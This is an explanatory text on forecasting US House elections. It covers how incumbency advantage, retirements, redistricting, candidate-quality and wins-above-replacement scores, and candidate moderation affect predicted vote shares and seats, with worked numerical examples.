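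An incumbent's value in seats can be calculated from the predicted vote shares. In the earlier example, the Gelman-King regression predicted 59.3 percent for the Democrats with their incumbent running and 55.3 percent without her. With a four-point error, their probability of winning is 0.99 if she runs and 0.91 if she doesn't. Her retirement therefore lowers their expected vote share by four points but their expected number of seats by only 0.08.

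PlanScore offers a more recent model that starts from the presidential vote and publishes its coefficients. Before adjustments for particular states and years, its equation for Congress is roughly

*v* = 51 + 0.87 × (*p* − 51.5) + 4 × *I*

where *v* is the Democratic House vote share, *p* is the Democratic presidential share in the district, and *I* marks incumbents as before, with Democrats as Party A. The estimated incumbency advantage of four points has a 95 percent range from two to five. In a district where the Democratic presidential candidate received 54 percent, the equation gives a Democratic House candidate 53.2 percent in an open seat, 57.2 as an incumbent and 49.2 against a Republican incumbent.

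PlanScore's estimate of the incumbency advantage, four points, is higher than most of the recent estimates in the last section, partly because it uses elections back to 2011. PlanScore's model lets the advantage vary between elections, typically by about two points. Its predictions also include adjustments for 2024, so the advantage it applies may not be four points.

The slope on the presidential vote in PlanScore's equation is about 0.87 with a term for incumbency and about 1.04 without one. Strongly Democratic districts usually have Democratic incumbents and strongly Republican ones usually have Republican incumbents, so without that term the slope includes part of the incumbents' effect.

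Adding an incumbency bonus to an equation that leaves out incumbency counts part of the incumbency advantage twice. In a district where the Democratic presidential candidate received 65 percent of the vote, the equation with incumbency predicts 62.7 percent for a new Democratic candidate and 66.7 percent for a Democratic incumbent. The equation without incumbency predicts 65.0 percent, which already reflects the incumbents such districts tend to have. Adding the four-point bonus to that gives 69.0 percent, which is 2.3 points too high for an incumbent. A similar problem arises with baselines that include past House races, such as the index from Inside Elections.

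Users of PlanScore's website can mark which seats on a map have incumbents. If they mark none, the tool uses the equation without incumbency, so its prediction assumes a typical mix of incumbents rather than all open seats. If they mark even one, the tool uses the equation with incumbency for the whole map and treats the unmarked seats as open, so it makes little sense to mark one well-known member and ignore the other incumbents.

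PlanScore turns vote shares into probabilities by drawing 1,000 sets of plausible values for its coefficients and predicting every district with each set. It also adds random variation between election years, which can move all the districts together. A party that wins a district in 700 of the 1,000 predictions has a 70 percent chance of winning it.

### Retirements, primary defeats and redrawn districts

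When a member retires, the forecaster sets *I* to zero, and how far the party's expected seat total falls depends on the district. Suppose each party in the invented state holds the districts where it leads. If Party A's member in District 4 retires, the party's expected vote share there falls from 53 to 51 percent, and its expected total falls from 4.05 seats to 3.87. If its member in District 1 retires, the total hardly changes.

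Members of Congress retire more often from districts where their departure is more likely to lose their party the seat. Ebanks and colleagues found that the rate of voluntary retirement was more than three times as high among the members with the greatest estimated risk of defeat as among the safest. Among the safest members, voluntary departures were about as common as those caused by death, serious illness or jail, but among the most endangered they were about 3.5 times as common. A forecaster who assumes that retirements will be spread evenly across districts will probably underestimate their effect on seats.

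Early forecasts have to allow for members who haven't announced their plans. If Party A's member in District 4 has a 90 percent chance of running again, the party's chance of holding the seat is 0.9 × 0.77 + 0.1 × 0.60, or about 0.75. Once the member decides, the forecaster can use 0.77 if the member is running and 0.60 if not.

A member who loses a primary leaves an open seat in November, so the party's new nominee gets no incumbency bonus and *I* is zero. The new nominee may also be stronger or weaker than usual, but a separate adjustment covers that. If redistricting forces a Democratic and a Republican member to run against each other, their bonuses roughly cancel out, so *I* is also zero.

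Redrawn districts are harder because many voters may never have had the member as their representative. As the last section explained, some of an incumbent's advantage comes from people she has already represented, while money or a weak opponent can help her throughout the district. One way to adjust the bonus is

Adjusted advantage = *c* + *f* × *p*

*c* is the part that applies throughout the district, *p* is the extra support among her old voters, and *f* is their share of the new district's voters. *The Second Time's the Charm* (Born 2025) recommends finding *f* with the Missouri Census Data Center's Geographic Correspondence Engine, a tool for comparing one set of boundaries with another.

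Suppose the usual two-point advantage in District 4 consists of 0.5 points that apply everywhere and 1.5 that come from voters the incumbent already represented. If those voters make up only 40 percent of the new district, the adjusted advantage is 0.5 + 0.4 × 1.5 = 1.1 points, and Party A's chance of holding the seat falls from 0.77 to 0.70. The new lines may also have changed the district's baseline, which could easily matter more than the 0.9 points of lost incumbency advantage.

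Redistricting could also affect who runs against the incumbent. Born mentions a suggestion that strong challengers are more likely to run early in a redistricting cycle because, if they win, they won't face another redrawing for some time. Forecasters therefore have a reason to be cautious about incumbents on a new map, but no estimate of how much to subtract. The reasoning is weaker when states redraw their maps mid-decade.

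### Why most incumbents win with a small advantage

In the 2024 general election, by FairVote's count, 372 of 383 House incumbents won. Another four had already lost primaries.

The re-election rate would have been nearly as high without any incumbency advantage. FairVote estimates that incumbency adds 1.1 points to an average incumbent's vote share. Removing that advantage would reduce the incumbent's margin by 2.2 points, which would have changed the result only for incumbents who won by less than that. FairVote found that 84 percent of all House seats were either uncontested or won by at least ten points.

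The invented state works the same way, even though half of its districts are close. If all eight members run in the districts where their parties lead, about 85 percent of them would be expected to win with no incumbency advantage, and 92 percent with a two-point advantage.

### Whether incumbents have become harder to defeat

Ebanks and colleagues directly estimated the risk of defeat, which they define as the probability that someone who wins a House seat would lose the next primary or general election if she ran. They include members who retire, so they have to estimate what would have happened if those members had run.

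The data cover 14,710 contests between 1954 and 2020. The estimated incumbency advantage rose from about two points of vote share to about ten in the late 1980s, then fell back to two. Incumbents' average risk of defeat showed no trend, but the risk depended heavily on the type of election and on whether the incumbent belonged to the president's party, as the table shows.

| Election | President's party | Other party |
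|---|---|---|
| Midterm | 20.7% | 2.3% |
| Presidential | 6.6% | 7.9% |

The reported overall average is 10.9 percent, although the simple average of these four figures is 9.4. The difference between the parties at midterms is more useful to a forecaster than either average. Members of the president's party have faced about a one-in-five risk of defeat at midterms, even in the decades when the incumbency advantage was largest.

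Ebanks and colleagues explain the constant risk by how widely results could vary. They calculated the probability that a party expected to receive 50 percent of the vote in a district would end up between 45 and 55 percent. That probability was about 65 percent in the 1950s and is again in the 2020s, but it fell as low as 40 percent in between. Incumbents faced the most unpredictable elections in the years when their advantage was largest.

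A rough calculation shows how a larger incumbency advantage and larger errors can offset each other. If errors follow a normal distribution, a 65 percent chance of an error within five points implies a standard deviation of about 5.3 points, and a 40 percent chance implies about 9.5. A member whose party would receive 58 percent of the vote without her has about a 3 percent chance of losing, whether she has a two-point advantage with the smaller standard deviation or a ten-point advantage with the larger one.

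But this doesn't hold in every district. In a district where the party would receive 52 percent of the vote without its incumbent, the same calculation gives a 23 percent risk of defeat with the small advantage and 10 percent with the large one. In very safe districts, the risk is slightly higher with the large advantage and the larger error. The average risk can therefore stay the same while the risk falls in close districts and rises in very safe ones, and seat forecasts depend mostly on the close districts.

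The model has predicted well in elections not used to fit it, with its 95 percent ranges containing 95.1 percent of district results. However, these tests excluded the first election of each redistricting decade, when incumbents have the largest number of unfamiliar voters. The estimates also rely on assumptions about how retiring members would have done if they had run, which nobody can observe.

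The 2024 election gives some idea of how much those assumptions matter. If 2024 had been an average presidential year, about 7 percent of sitting members, or roughly 31 people, would have lost had they all run. FairVote counted 15 who did lose. To reach 31, more than a third of the 46 members who retired would have had to lose if they had run. Some probably would have, since endangered members retire more often, but a third seems high when only 4 percent of those who ran were defeated. A single election can easily be below average, and the risk may also have fallen since 2020, when the researchers' data end.

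## Measuring how strong a candidate is

A forecast that adds the same two points for every incumbent ignores how popular each one is, and it treats every newcomer as a typical candidate. To do better, a forecaster needs a measure of *candidate quality*, a person's ability to win votes apart from party, incumbency and the national mood. Some measures are available before the vote, and others depend on a candidate's past results.

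### Experience, money and endorsements

Hall and Snyder used Jacobson's test, which is whether a candidate has ever held elected office. People who pass it have won at least once, so they probably know how to run a campaign and already have some supporters. In Ohio's 9th District in 2022, J.R. Majewski, who had never held office, beat two state legislators in the Republican primary. National Republicans stopped spending on his race after allegations that he had misrepresented his military record, and he lost a district that Trump had carried. But Sarah Palin, a former governor of Alaska, passed the test and still lost to Mary Peltola twice that year. Split Ticket's *Our 2022 House Wins Above Replacement (WAR) Model* attributes her weakness to unpopularity and many controversies.

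The test also doesn't count experience outside politics, although party leaders looking for appealing candidates in 2026 often chose military veterans, according to Brookings' *Assessing the role of candidate quality in the 2026 midterms*.

Fundraising reflects some strengths that previous office misses, such as a wide network or a talent for attracting attention. But donors also favor likely winners, whether they are newcomers or incumbents. In their 2025 model of House candidates for the newsletter Strength In Numbers, Morris and Rieke use only contributions from individuals, which largely avoids the effect of corporate committees' preference for incumbents.

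Strong candidates also choose favorable years and districts, which makes experience and money look more valuable than they are. Suppose experienced challengers average 48 percent of the vote and inexperienced ones average 42. If the experienced challengers ran in districts where their party's baseline was three points higher, and in years when the national swing was one point more favorable to their party, that leaves only two of the six points for candidate quality to explain.

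DeLuca (2023), in *Measuring Candidate Quality using Local Newspaper Endorsements*, used the judgment of editorial boards, drawing on more than 22,000 endorsements by local newspapers for elections between 1950 and 2022. Many newspapers favor one party, so he estimated each newspaper's slant together with the difference in quality between the candidates. If a newspaper nearly always endorses Republicans, another Republican endorsement is weak evidence of quality, but an endorsement of a Democrat suggests that she is much better than her opponent.

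In *Newspaper Endorsements and the Importance of Candidate Quality in Politics*, DeLuca defines quality as the attributes that make someone better at governing, such as competence, experience and honesty. These aren't quite the same as the ability to win votes, so a dull but capable legislator could score well. Editorial boards may also favor incumbents because they know them better, and a measure based on endorsements becomes harder to use as local papers close.

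### How many votes quality is worth

In *A drag on the ticket?*, DeLuca, Moskowitz and Schneer estimated how the quality of House candidates and of their party's statewide candidates affected House races between 1950 and 2022. The *American Journal of Political Science* published a summary of the study in December 2025. At first, a much better candidate for governor or senator seemed to help the party's House candidates in the same state by one or two points. But the effect disappeared once the researchers accounted for the House candidates' quality and ideology. Parties with strong statewide candidates evidently tended to have strong House candidates too.

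This study suggests subtracting all of a candidate's personal advantage from a statewide result before using it as a House baseline. If a governor runs three points ahead of a typical candidate of her party, a forecaster would subtract all three points, rather than leave in one or two on the theory that her popularity helps the rest of the ticket.

House candidates' own quality mattered much more. An increase of one standard deviation in quality, roughly the difference between an average candidate and one better than 84 percent of the others, was associated with about four more percentage points of vote share. An increase of one standard deviation in ideological extremity was associated with about two fewer points.

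Four points is probably too many for a current forecast. It is an average over seven decades, and DeLuca and colleagues found that the effect had weakened in recent years. Four points also leaves little room for other influences. Kenny and colleagues estimated that everything a presidential baseline omits, including incumbency and candidates, typically amounts to about 4.5 points in a district. If quality had a standard deviation of four points and were independent of the other causes, those causes together would have a standard deviation of only about two points.

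The 2026 results also point to smaller effects. In *Turnout and the uniform partisan swing*, Grossmann (2026) interviewed the analyst Will Jordan, who had compared House results with earlier presidential votes in each election since 1994. Nearly every district moved toward the Democrats in 2026, and few candidates finished far above or below their party. Earlier wave elections had many more exceptions.

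### Wins above replacement

*Wins above replacement* (WAR), named after a baseball statistic, is the actual result of a race minus an estimate of the result typical candidates would have produced. *Full Wins Above Replacement (WAR) Database* (Jain, 2025) gives the example of a race that the Democrat should have won by one point but won by four. The score is D+3 in points of margin, which equals 1.5 points of vote share.

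Jain co-founded Split Ticket, the election analysis site that publishes the best-known WAR scores. Split Ticket's *Deconstructing WAR* (2025) explains the 2024 model, which uses a regression to predict the gap between the House margin and the presidential margin in each district. In 2024, incumbents' margins were about three points better than those of comparable newcomers. If Harris carried a district by three points and the Democratic incumbent won it by four, he ran one point ahead of her when the average incumbent would have run three points ahead, so his score is about −2.

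The model also adjusts for how far each district has moved in presidential voting since 2016 and 2020. Voters who change parties often do so first in presidential elections and later in other races, a pattern called *downballot lag*. Ritchie Torres, a New York Democrat, scores about −1 even though he ran eight points of margin ahead of Harris in 2024. His district had moved about 22 points toward Trump in four years, so the model predicted that even a new Democratic candidate would run six points ahead of Harris. Incumbency adds three points, which brings the expected lead to nine, one more than Torres's actual lead.

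The adjustments for spending and demographics have little effect on most scores. The spending adjustment is zero whenever both parties spend more than $1.5 million, as they do in nearly every close race, so any votes that extra money wins in those races count as candidate quality. *Democrats' Moneyball metric is a swing and a miss* (Morris, 2026) cites a journalist's report that some candidates who felt sure of winning still pressed allied groups to spend more in order to raise the candidates' WAR scores.

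Morris and Rieke's model uses different information and makes a different comparison.

| | Split Ticket, 2024 | Morris and Rieke |
|---|---|---|
| Presidential vote | Same election, plus swings since 2016 and 2020 | Earlier elections only |
| Incumbency | Included | Included |
| Previous office | Not included | Included |
| Money | Spending, mainly in lopsided races | Share of individual contributions |
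| Demographics | Included, with a small effect | Included |
| What the score compares | Real result and expected result | Simulated results with the candidate and with a replacement |
| Who gets a score | One score for each race | Each candidate separately |
| Uncertainty | Single figure | Range |

Morris and Rieke's model first simulates whether a replacement candidate has held office, then how much money that person would raise, and finally how skilled that person would be. It predicts the vote with the replacement on the ballot and with the real candidate, then takes the difference. It repeats this thousands of times to produce a range.

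The political scientists Adam Bonica and Jake Grumbach have also criticized Split Ticket's scores, objecting that the scores don't closely follow the raw gap between House and presidential margins. According to Split Ticket, the two would predict each race from information available before the election and then compare the result with that prediction. In Data4Democracy's *The New York Times’ “Moderation Advantage” Is a Statistical Illusion*, Bonica accounts for both money and incumbency when comparing candidates.

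Split Ticket replies that its scores differ from the raw gap because much of that gap comes from incumbency and downballot lag. It concedes there is a good argument for not adjusting for money. Raising money is one of the things strong candidates do, so subtracting the effect of money removes some of the quality the analyst wants to measure.

### One race, three scores

Mariannette Miller-Meeks, the Republican incumbent in Iowa's 1st District, won by 0.2 points in 2024, while Trump carried the district by about eight. A typical Republican incumbent would have run three points ahead of Trump and won by about 11. Split Ticket's method, without its adjustments for past swings, money and demographics, puts her almost 11 points below expectations.

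Morris and Rieke's model doesn't use Trump's 2024 margin. If it predicts, from earlier votes and other information, that Miller-Meeks will win by four points and that a typical Republican would win by three, her score is +1. Her actual result affects the score only by changing the estimate of her skill, which the model also bases on her other races and holds constant throughout her career. Split Ticket says this approach rates her as better than a replacement.

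The method that Split Ticket attributes to Bonica and Grumbach would compare the same four-point prediction with the real result, giving a score of −3.8. With these illustrative predictions, one race gets scores of about −11, −4 and +1.

Split Ticket argues that judging a candidate requires knowing how the district voted for president in the same election. The argument is persuasive for Miller-Meeks, who ran eight points behind Trump. House Republicans nationally did about as well as Trump, so his personal appeal doesn't explain the gap. But forecasters don't have the presidential vote in advance, and midterms don't include one.

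The choice of method also affects which party seems to have benefited more from candidate quality in 2024. Split Ticket's *Our 2024 Wins Above Replacement (WAR) Models* (2025) counts 11 House races decided by candidate quality, ten of them won by Democrats. Morris and Rieke also identified seats that a replacement candidate would probably have lost, but these were split about evenly between the parties. They think Trump did better than expected, rather than House Republicans doing worse.

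Split Ticket's scores can't show that one party had better candidates everywhere, because they measure each race against the rest of that year's races. The scores averaged D+2.4 in 69 battleground districts and R+0.3 in the other 328 contested ones, or only about D+0.2 overall. If every Democratic candidate had been five points better, the model would have treated them as typical.

For predicting seats, a candidate's effect on their party's chance of winning is more useful than their effect on its margin. Morris and Rieke call the effect on the chance of winning WARP. They estimate that David Valadao, a California Republican, was 67 percentage points more likely to win his seat than a replacement. Lauren Boebert's margin in Colorado's 4th District was 8.6 points worse than a typical Republican's would have been, but the seat is so Republican that either candidate would almost certainly have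 won.

A candidate can have a negative WAR and a positive WARP. Andrea Salinas, an Oregon Democrat, was expected to do 1.5 points worse than a replacement but was eight percentage points more likely to win, because her abilities were better known than a replacement's would be. Suppose a party expects 52 percent of the vote with a familiar candidate, with a standard deviation of three points, and 52.75 percent with an unknown one, with a standard deviation of six. The familiar candidate has about a 75 percent chance of winning, and the unknown one has about a 68 percent chance.

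### Chance and local swings

A WAR score contains everything that the model failed to predict:

Score = difference in candidate quality + local swing + chance

Wisconsin's 2022 Senate race shows how large the local part can be. The Republican Ron Johnson beat Mandela Barnes by one point. Split Ticket's earlier model predicted that Republicans would win by five with typical candidates, so Barnes's score was D+4. But the Democratic governor, Tony Evers, won by nearly four points on the same ballot, and Democrats did well across the state. Split Ticket's *An Update To Our Historical Wins-Above-Replacement (WAR) Models* (2025) describes a new version that takes more account of conditions in each state. The new version predicted that Johnson would win by 1.4 points, which lowered Barnes's score to D+0.4 and attributed about nine-tenths of his apparent strength to conditions in Wisconsin.

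A House district can swing differently from its state, and a model that adjusts for the statewide swing won't remove that difference. Some analysts, including Caley and Wertheimer (2026) in *2026 Election Recap I*, have tried comparing candidates within the same precincts.

Chance is harder to remove because each race happens only once. In its original 2022 scores, Split Ticket warned against ranking Pat Ryan of New York (D+2.5) above Susan Wild of Pennsylvania (D+2.2), but thought both were probably stronger than Eric Sorensen of Illinois (D+0.7). Even that comparison seems too confident, since Morris recalls that the ranges around Strength In Numbers' scores could reach double digits, and a difference of less than two points is small compared with the 3.6-point revision in Wisconsin.

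### How much carries over to the next election

WAR scores are not pure chance, because a candidate's score in one election helps predict the score in the next. Split Ticket's *Electability, Ideology, and the 2022 Midterms* found that, on average, about half of a candidate's 2020 score carried over to 2022. Incumbents again kept about half of their scores in 2024. Some candidates were much more consistent. Alex Mooney, a West Virginia Republican, ran 10, 10 and 9 points behind expectations in 2018, 2020 and 2022. Brian Fitzpatrick, a Pennsylvania Republican, ran more than ten points ahead in all three elections.

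A forecaster should therefore shrink each score toward zero before using it. If a member scored D+8 last time and half of that carries over, the best estimate for the next election is D+4, or two points of vote share. An extreme score usually combines a candidate's real strength or weakness with luck that exaggerated it, and that luck is unlikely to repeat.

Several elections deserve more trust than one. Suppose half the variance in scores comes from lasting differences and half from influences that change independently each time. The forecaster should then multiply the average of *n* past scores by

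*n* ÷ (*n* + 1)

The multiplier for a candidate's average score is one-half after one election, two-thirds after two and three-quarters after three. Mooney's three scores averaged about 9.7 points below expectations, so the estimate for his next race in a similar district would be about 7.3 points below. A newcomer has no score, so the starting estimate is zero.

Morris argues that WAR predicts future results poorly, and that people confuse three things: how far a candidate beat a model's expectations, how much of that the candidate caused, and how much better that candidate would do than another nominee next time. His criticism is compatible with Split Ticket's finding. If scores are equally spread out in both elections and half of a candidate's score carries over, the correlation is 0.5, and the first score explains only a quarter of the variance in the second. If the standard deviation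 is six points, knowing the previous score reduces the typical prediction error only from six points to about 5.2.

Even the part that carries over isn't all candidate quality. A district may regularly vote differently for the House than for president, for local reasons the model doesn't capture, and any member who represents it will keep getting credit or blame for the difference. On the other hand, a change of opponent can make a member look less consistent than they are, because Split Ticket's score measures the difference between two candidates. A member whose appeal never changes can score well against a weak challenger and badly against a strong one.

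Sean Patrick Maloney scored D+6.4 in 2020. Two years later he moved to New York's 17th District, which overlapped with only about a quarter of his old district's territory, and lost by less than a point. His original score for that race was R+2.7. He faced a different opponent in an unusually bad year for New York Democrats, so his own appeal may not have fallen by the full nine points between the two scores. Split Ticket also compared him with a generic Democratic incumbent, although most of the voters were new to him. If the model gave him the full incumbency advantage, its prediction for him was too high. A score therefore needs extra shrinking when a member changes districts or a state redraws the lines.

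Older scores probably need more shrinking too. Split Ticket's *Candidate Quality And The Democrats’ 2026 House Playing Field* (2025) reports that large overperformances have become much rarer since Trump entered politics. A candidate who beat expectations by ten points in 2018 may have done so because voters were more willing to split their tickets then.

### Equal points in unequal districts

All these scores depend on how well the analyst expects a typical candidate to do. For a chart of 12 Senate races published after the 2026 election, DeLuca calculated the expected vote share in each state by just adding 7.5 points to Harris's 2024 share, then treated the difference between the actual and expected results as the candidate's performance.

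Matt Bruenig objected to this method in Jacobin's *Did Moderate Democrats Really Outperform the Left?* (2026). He imagined one House district where Harris got 80 percent of the vote and another where she got 20 percent. To run ten points ahead of her, the Democrat in the first district would have to win half of the voters who had not supported Harris, while the Democrat in the second would need only one in eight. Bruenig suggested that equally good candidates should win the same percentage of these voters.

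To test Bruenig's alternative, suppose the national Democratic vote rises by 7.5 points, from 49.2 to 56.7 percent. Under his suggestion, Democrats have converted about 14.8 percent of the voters they lacked. The table compares this with a gain of equal points everywhere and with a case where nobody switches parties but Republicans vote at 74 percent of the Democratic rate. All three produce about the same national result.

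| Harris's share | Equal points | Equal conversion | Lower Republican turnout |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 87.5 | 83.0 | 84.4 |
| 65 | 72.5 | 70.2 | 71.5 |
| 50 | 57.5 | 57.4 | 57.5 |
| 35 | 42.5 | 44.6 | 42.1 |
| 20 | 27.5 | 31.8 | 25.3 |

A candidate's measured strength can depend on whether we expect every district to gain the same number of points or to convert the same percentage of its non-Democratic voters. The two methods give almost the same result in an evenly divided district, but they differ in lopsided ones. In the most Democratic district, a Democrat who gets 85 percent is 2.5 points below expectations by the first method and two points above by the second. In the least Democratic district, a Democrat who gets 28 percent is half a point above expectations by the first method and 3.8 points below by the second.

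So Bruenig is right that expecting the same point swing everywhere is a poor way to judge candidates in lopsided districts. However, his alternative works only if the swing came from people switching to the Democrats. The analyst Lenny Bronner told Grossmann that most of the Democrats' gains in the 2026 Senate races came from differences in turnout. That favors the figures in the last column, where the expected swing is smaller than Bruenig's in heavily Republican districts and slightly larger in heavily Democratic ones. Those figures also match an equal shift on the logit scale, which some seat forecasts use.

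Bruenig's objection matters less for a Senate chart than for a comparison of House members, because few states are as lopsided as the safest House districts. It also applies to parts of more elaborate models, such as Split Ticket's incumbency adjustment, which is three points of margin, or 1.5 points of vote share, everywhere. To gain that much, an incumbent must win over 7.5 percent of the other voters in a district where her party usually gets 80 percent, but fewer than 2 percent where it usually gets 20.

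### Counting the same votes twice

Incumbency and candidate quality overlap, so a forecaster who adds both can count some votes twice. Suppose Party A's member in District 4 of the invented state ran eight points of margin ahead of her party's presidential candidate at the last election. If incumbency accounts for three of those points, her candidate-quality score is five, which the forecaster shrinks to 2.5 for the next election. The forecaster should then add 3 + 2.5 = 5.5 points of margin, or 2.75 points of vote share. A typical Party A candidate would receive 51 percent in the district, so the member's expected share is 53.75 percent. With a four-point error, she has an 83 percent chance of winning.

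Adding three points for incumbency to the whole eight-point lead gives 11 points of margin and an expected share of 56.5 percent. Her chance of winning then appears to be 95 percent. This calculation is wrong because it counts the incumbency advantage twice and doesn't shrink the score.

Adding a bonus for experience may count some of the incumbency advantage twice, because every incumbent has held elected office. Estimates of the incumbency advantage based on retirements include the average talent of departing members, so a forecaster who uses one should add only the amount by which a particular member is better than other incumbents. A WAR score that compares a sitting member with a newcomer already includes the value of holding office.

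Forecasters can reduce the problem by estimating the effects together. *ElectIt*, the 2026 forecast by Ebanks, Katz and King, used a single model that included incumbency, strategic retirements and the records of people who had run for legislative office before. If the member in the District 4 example retires, Party A's expected share falls by 2.75 points, of which incumbency accounts for 1.5.

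## Whether moderate candidates win more votes and seats

Forecasters have no past results for a new candidate, but they usually know the candidate's political positions before the election. Moderate candidates are those closer to the political center than is usual in their party. If they reliably win more votes, forecasters could allow for that in advance, and a party could gain seats by nominating them. Analysts of recent elections have estimated the gain at anywhere from a quarter of a percentage point of vote share to more than four points. Much of the disagreement is about who counts as a moderate and whom to compare them with.

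### Why moderation might help, and why it might not

The case for moderates is that a candidate who moves toward the center can win over people whose views lie between the two parties while keeping most of her own party's voters. Most people who usually vote for a party will vote for almost anyone it nominates. Converting an opponent's supporter also helps her more than bringing out another supporter of her own. In the earlier example of a Democrat leading by 156,000 votes to 144,000, 3,000 people switching parties raised her share from 52 percent to 53. If 3,000 supporters who would have stayed home had voted for her instead, it would have risen only to about 52.5. Moving toward the center therefore helps a candidate as long as fewer than two of her own party's voters stay home for each opponent's voter she converts.

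Party loyalty limits how many people a moderate candidate can convert, since only about one voter in twenty split their ticket between president and House in 2024. Moderation could also reduce turnout among her own party's voters. Good Authority's *Do moderate candidates really do better in elections?* (2025), a review on a political science site, describes research by Austin Cutler, Hans Hassell and Kevin Reuning, who used surveys of more than 250,000 people from 2010 to 2022. People were more likely to turn out and vote for their party's House candidate when they saw that candidate as more extreme. An extreme opponent also motivated them, but less. On this evidence, an extreme Republican would gain votes on balance in a heavily Republican district and lose them in a heavily Democratic one. But it's hard to tell from surveys whether seeing a candidate as extreme makes people more enthusiastic,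 because people may describe a Republican as more conservative when they are already enthusiastic about him.

Voters also can't reward moderation they don't notice, and *Do Voters Know Enough to Punish Out-of-Step Congressional Candidates?* finds that people are surprisingly inaccurate at placing congressional candidates on an ideological scale. Positions matter much more in experiments where researchers supply the information. In *What Do We Learn From a Decade of Candidate Choice Conjoint Experiments?*, Coppock, Blyth and colleagues (2026) reanalyzed 243 studies in which people chose between hypothetical candidates. In the American studies, partisans typically preferred a candidate of the other party who shared their policy views to one of their own party who didn't. In a real House race, however, many voters know little about the candidates beyond their party.

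### The selection problem

Moderates tend to run in different districts from other candidates. A Democrat who holds a Republican-leaning district is usually moderate, and she is usually also a good campaigner, since poor campaigners rarely win such seats. A progressive in a safe district can keep the seat for decades despite being a poor campaigner. Comparing the two groups can therefore make moderation appear to win votes even if it has no effect.

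Suppose five moderate Democrats run in districts where a typical Democrat gets 46 percent, and five progressives run in districts where a typical Democrat gets 65 percent. In each group, the candidates' personal appeal is worth −6, −3, 0, 3 and 6 points. All five progressives win, and their average appeal is zero. Only the moderate with the most appeal wins, with 52 percent. A researcher who compares the incumbents two years later will find that the moderate runs six points ahead of a typical Democrat in her district, while the progressives on average run no better than one in theirs, although ideology didn't affect anyone's vote. This bias remains even though the comparison already adjusts for each district's partisanship. Luck decides some real elections, so the moderates who win are less exceptional than in this example, but the comparison still favors them.

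Morris raised this problem after the 2026 election. He thinks moderates' average score describes the races they ran in and can't be used to predict what would happen if a party nominated more of them. Noah Smith, a blogger who favors moderation, accepts a version of this point in Noahpinion's *Moderation is good for its own sake*. The Blue Dogs, the most moderate group of House Democrats, do well in their own districts but might do even worse than the progressives in the districts that elect progressives. This second caveat matters less for predicting seats, because those districts are rarely in doubt.

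### Evidence from roll calls, donors and close primaries

Canes-Wrone, Brady and Cogan (2002), in *Out of Step, Out of Office*, measured moderation by roll-call votes, the recorded votes members cast in Congress. They compared how often House members supported their party with how well they did in elections from 1956 to 1996, accounting for the district's ideology, the quality of the challenger and campaign spending. In every election, members who supported their party more received a lower vote share. Moving from the middle of the party to its extreme lowered an incumbent's vote share by about one to three percentage points and made defeat more likely, even in safe seats. Adjusting for district and challenger removes part of the selection problem, but everyone in the study had already won at least once, and the study had no direct measure of members' talent.

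Roll-call votes can't be used for people who have never served in Congress. Hall and Snyder (2015), in *Candidate Ideology and Electoral Success*, estimated candidates' ideology from their donors instead. A donor's score is the average roll-call score of the members he gives to, weighted by the size of each contribution. A candidate's score is the average of her donors' scores, weighted the same way:

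Candidate's score = (sum of donor score × contribution) ÷ total contributions

A candidate's score is the average of her donors' scores, weighted by how much each gave. On a scale where higher numbers are more conservative, a candidate who receives $3,000 from a donor who scores 0.24 and $1,000 from one who scores 0.64 has a score of 0.34. Hall and Snyder used only contributions received during the primary campaign, because some groups give to whoever looks likely to win in November, and their money would make strong candidates look moderate.

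Hall and Snyder used donors to score more than 5,000 candidates from 1980 to 2010 and analyzed races without an incumbent. Moderates did slightly worse than extreme candidates in primaries, but their advantage in general elections was large enough to make up for it. However, donor scores separate Democrats from Republicans much better than they separate moderates from other members of the same party. Among winners of these races, the correlation between donor scores and later roll-call scores was 0.92 overall, but only 0.61 among Democrats and 0.53 among Republicans. Hall and Snyder also couldn't tell whether voters were responding to ideology, since moderates may seem more competent or attract more endorsements.

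Close primaries allow a better comparison. In a 2015 study of House races from 1980 to 2010, Andrew Hall compared districts where a party narrowly nominated the more extreme of two candidates with districts where it narrowly nominated the more moderate one. Because the primaries were close, the two sets of districts should be alike on average, so districts that favor the other party can't explain the difference. Nominating the extremist lowered the party's vote share in November by about 9 to 13 percentage points and its chance of winning the seat by 35 to 54 points.

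These effects are far larger than most other estimates, partly because Hall concentrated on primaries in which the two candidates were far apart. Even this method can't separate ideology from other traits that extremists may share, such as less political experience. Later research also found smaller effects. In state legislative elections from 2000 to 2022, according to Good Authority, Cassandra Handan-Nader, Andrew Myers and Hall estimated that nominating the extremist in a close primary lowered the party's vote share by two to five points. Across all contested races, candidates one standard deviation more moderate gained 1.56 points, and the effect halved between 2000 and 2020. An influential 2018 study claimed a large advantage for moderates, but its authors have since corrected it and, according to Data4Democracy, call the evidence "far weaker than we previously thought."

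Canes-Wrone and Kistner (2022), in *Out of Step and Still in Congress?*, found that the benefit of being moderate in House elections declined gradually after 1980, most clearly for challengers. When they assumed that ideology mattered equally for incumbents and challengers, its effect in the elections from 2010 to 2016 was too small to distinguish from zero. When they estimated the two separately, the effect of challengers' ideology fell steadily, while the effect of incumbents' ideology stayed about the same, fell or rose, depending on the measure and the method. Good Authority interprets this as a lasting benefit for incumbents, which is a slightly stronger conclusion than the results support.

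Canes-Wrone and Kistner suggest that the difference arises because people know more about incumbents. Good Authority adds that shrinking local news coverage has made it harder to learn about challengers. If this explanation is right, forecasters should be especially cautious about adding points for a moderate challenger, even though parties argue most about which challengers to nominate.

### The dispute of 2025

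After Kamala Harris lost the 2024 election, the argument over moderates became part of a larger fight over the Democratic Party's direction. In *The Electoral Consequences of Ideological Persuasion*, Bonica, Rhee and Studen (2025) compared contests on the same ballot in the same precinct from 2016 to 2022. If a moderate Senate candidate runs ahead of a more extreme House candidate of the same party in one precinct, higher turnout can't be the reason, because the same people voted in both races.

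They measured ideology by the midpoint between the two candidates in each race. On a scale from 0 to 10, a Democrat at 2 and a Republican at 8 have a midpoint of 5. If people vote for the nearer candidate, the Democrat wins everyone below 5. If she moves to 3, the midpoint shifts to 5.5 and she gains the voters between 5 and 5.5. A one-standard-deviation shift in the midpoint changed vote share by only 0.6 points on average, and a candidate has to move twice that distance to shift the midpoint that far alone.

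Bonica and his coauthors concluded that the gains from moderation are modest and probably matter less than turnout. Their design deliberately holds turnout fixed, so it supports the claim that the gains are modest better than the comparison with turnout. They would need other evidence to show that ideological candidates bring out more voters. Smith objects to one common argument for that claim, that Democrats won with a more left-wing campaign in 2008 and lost after moving to the center in 2010. Candidates may have moved left in 2008 because voters already had, and the 2010 candidates might have done even worse without moving to the center.

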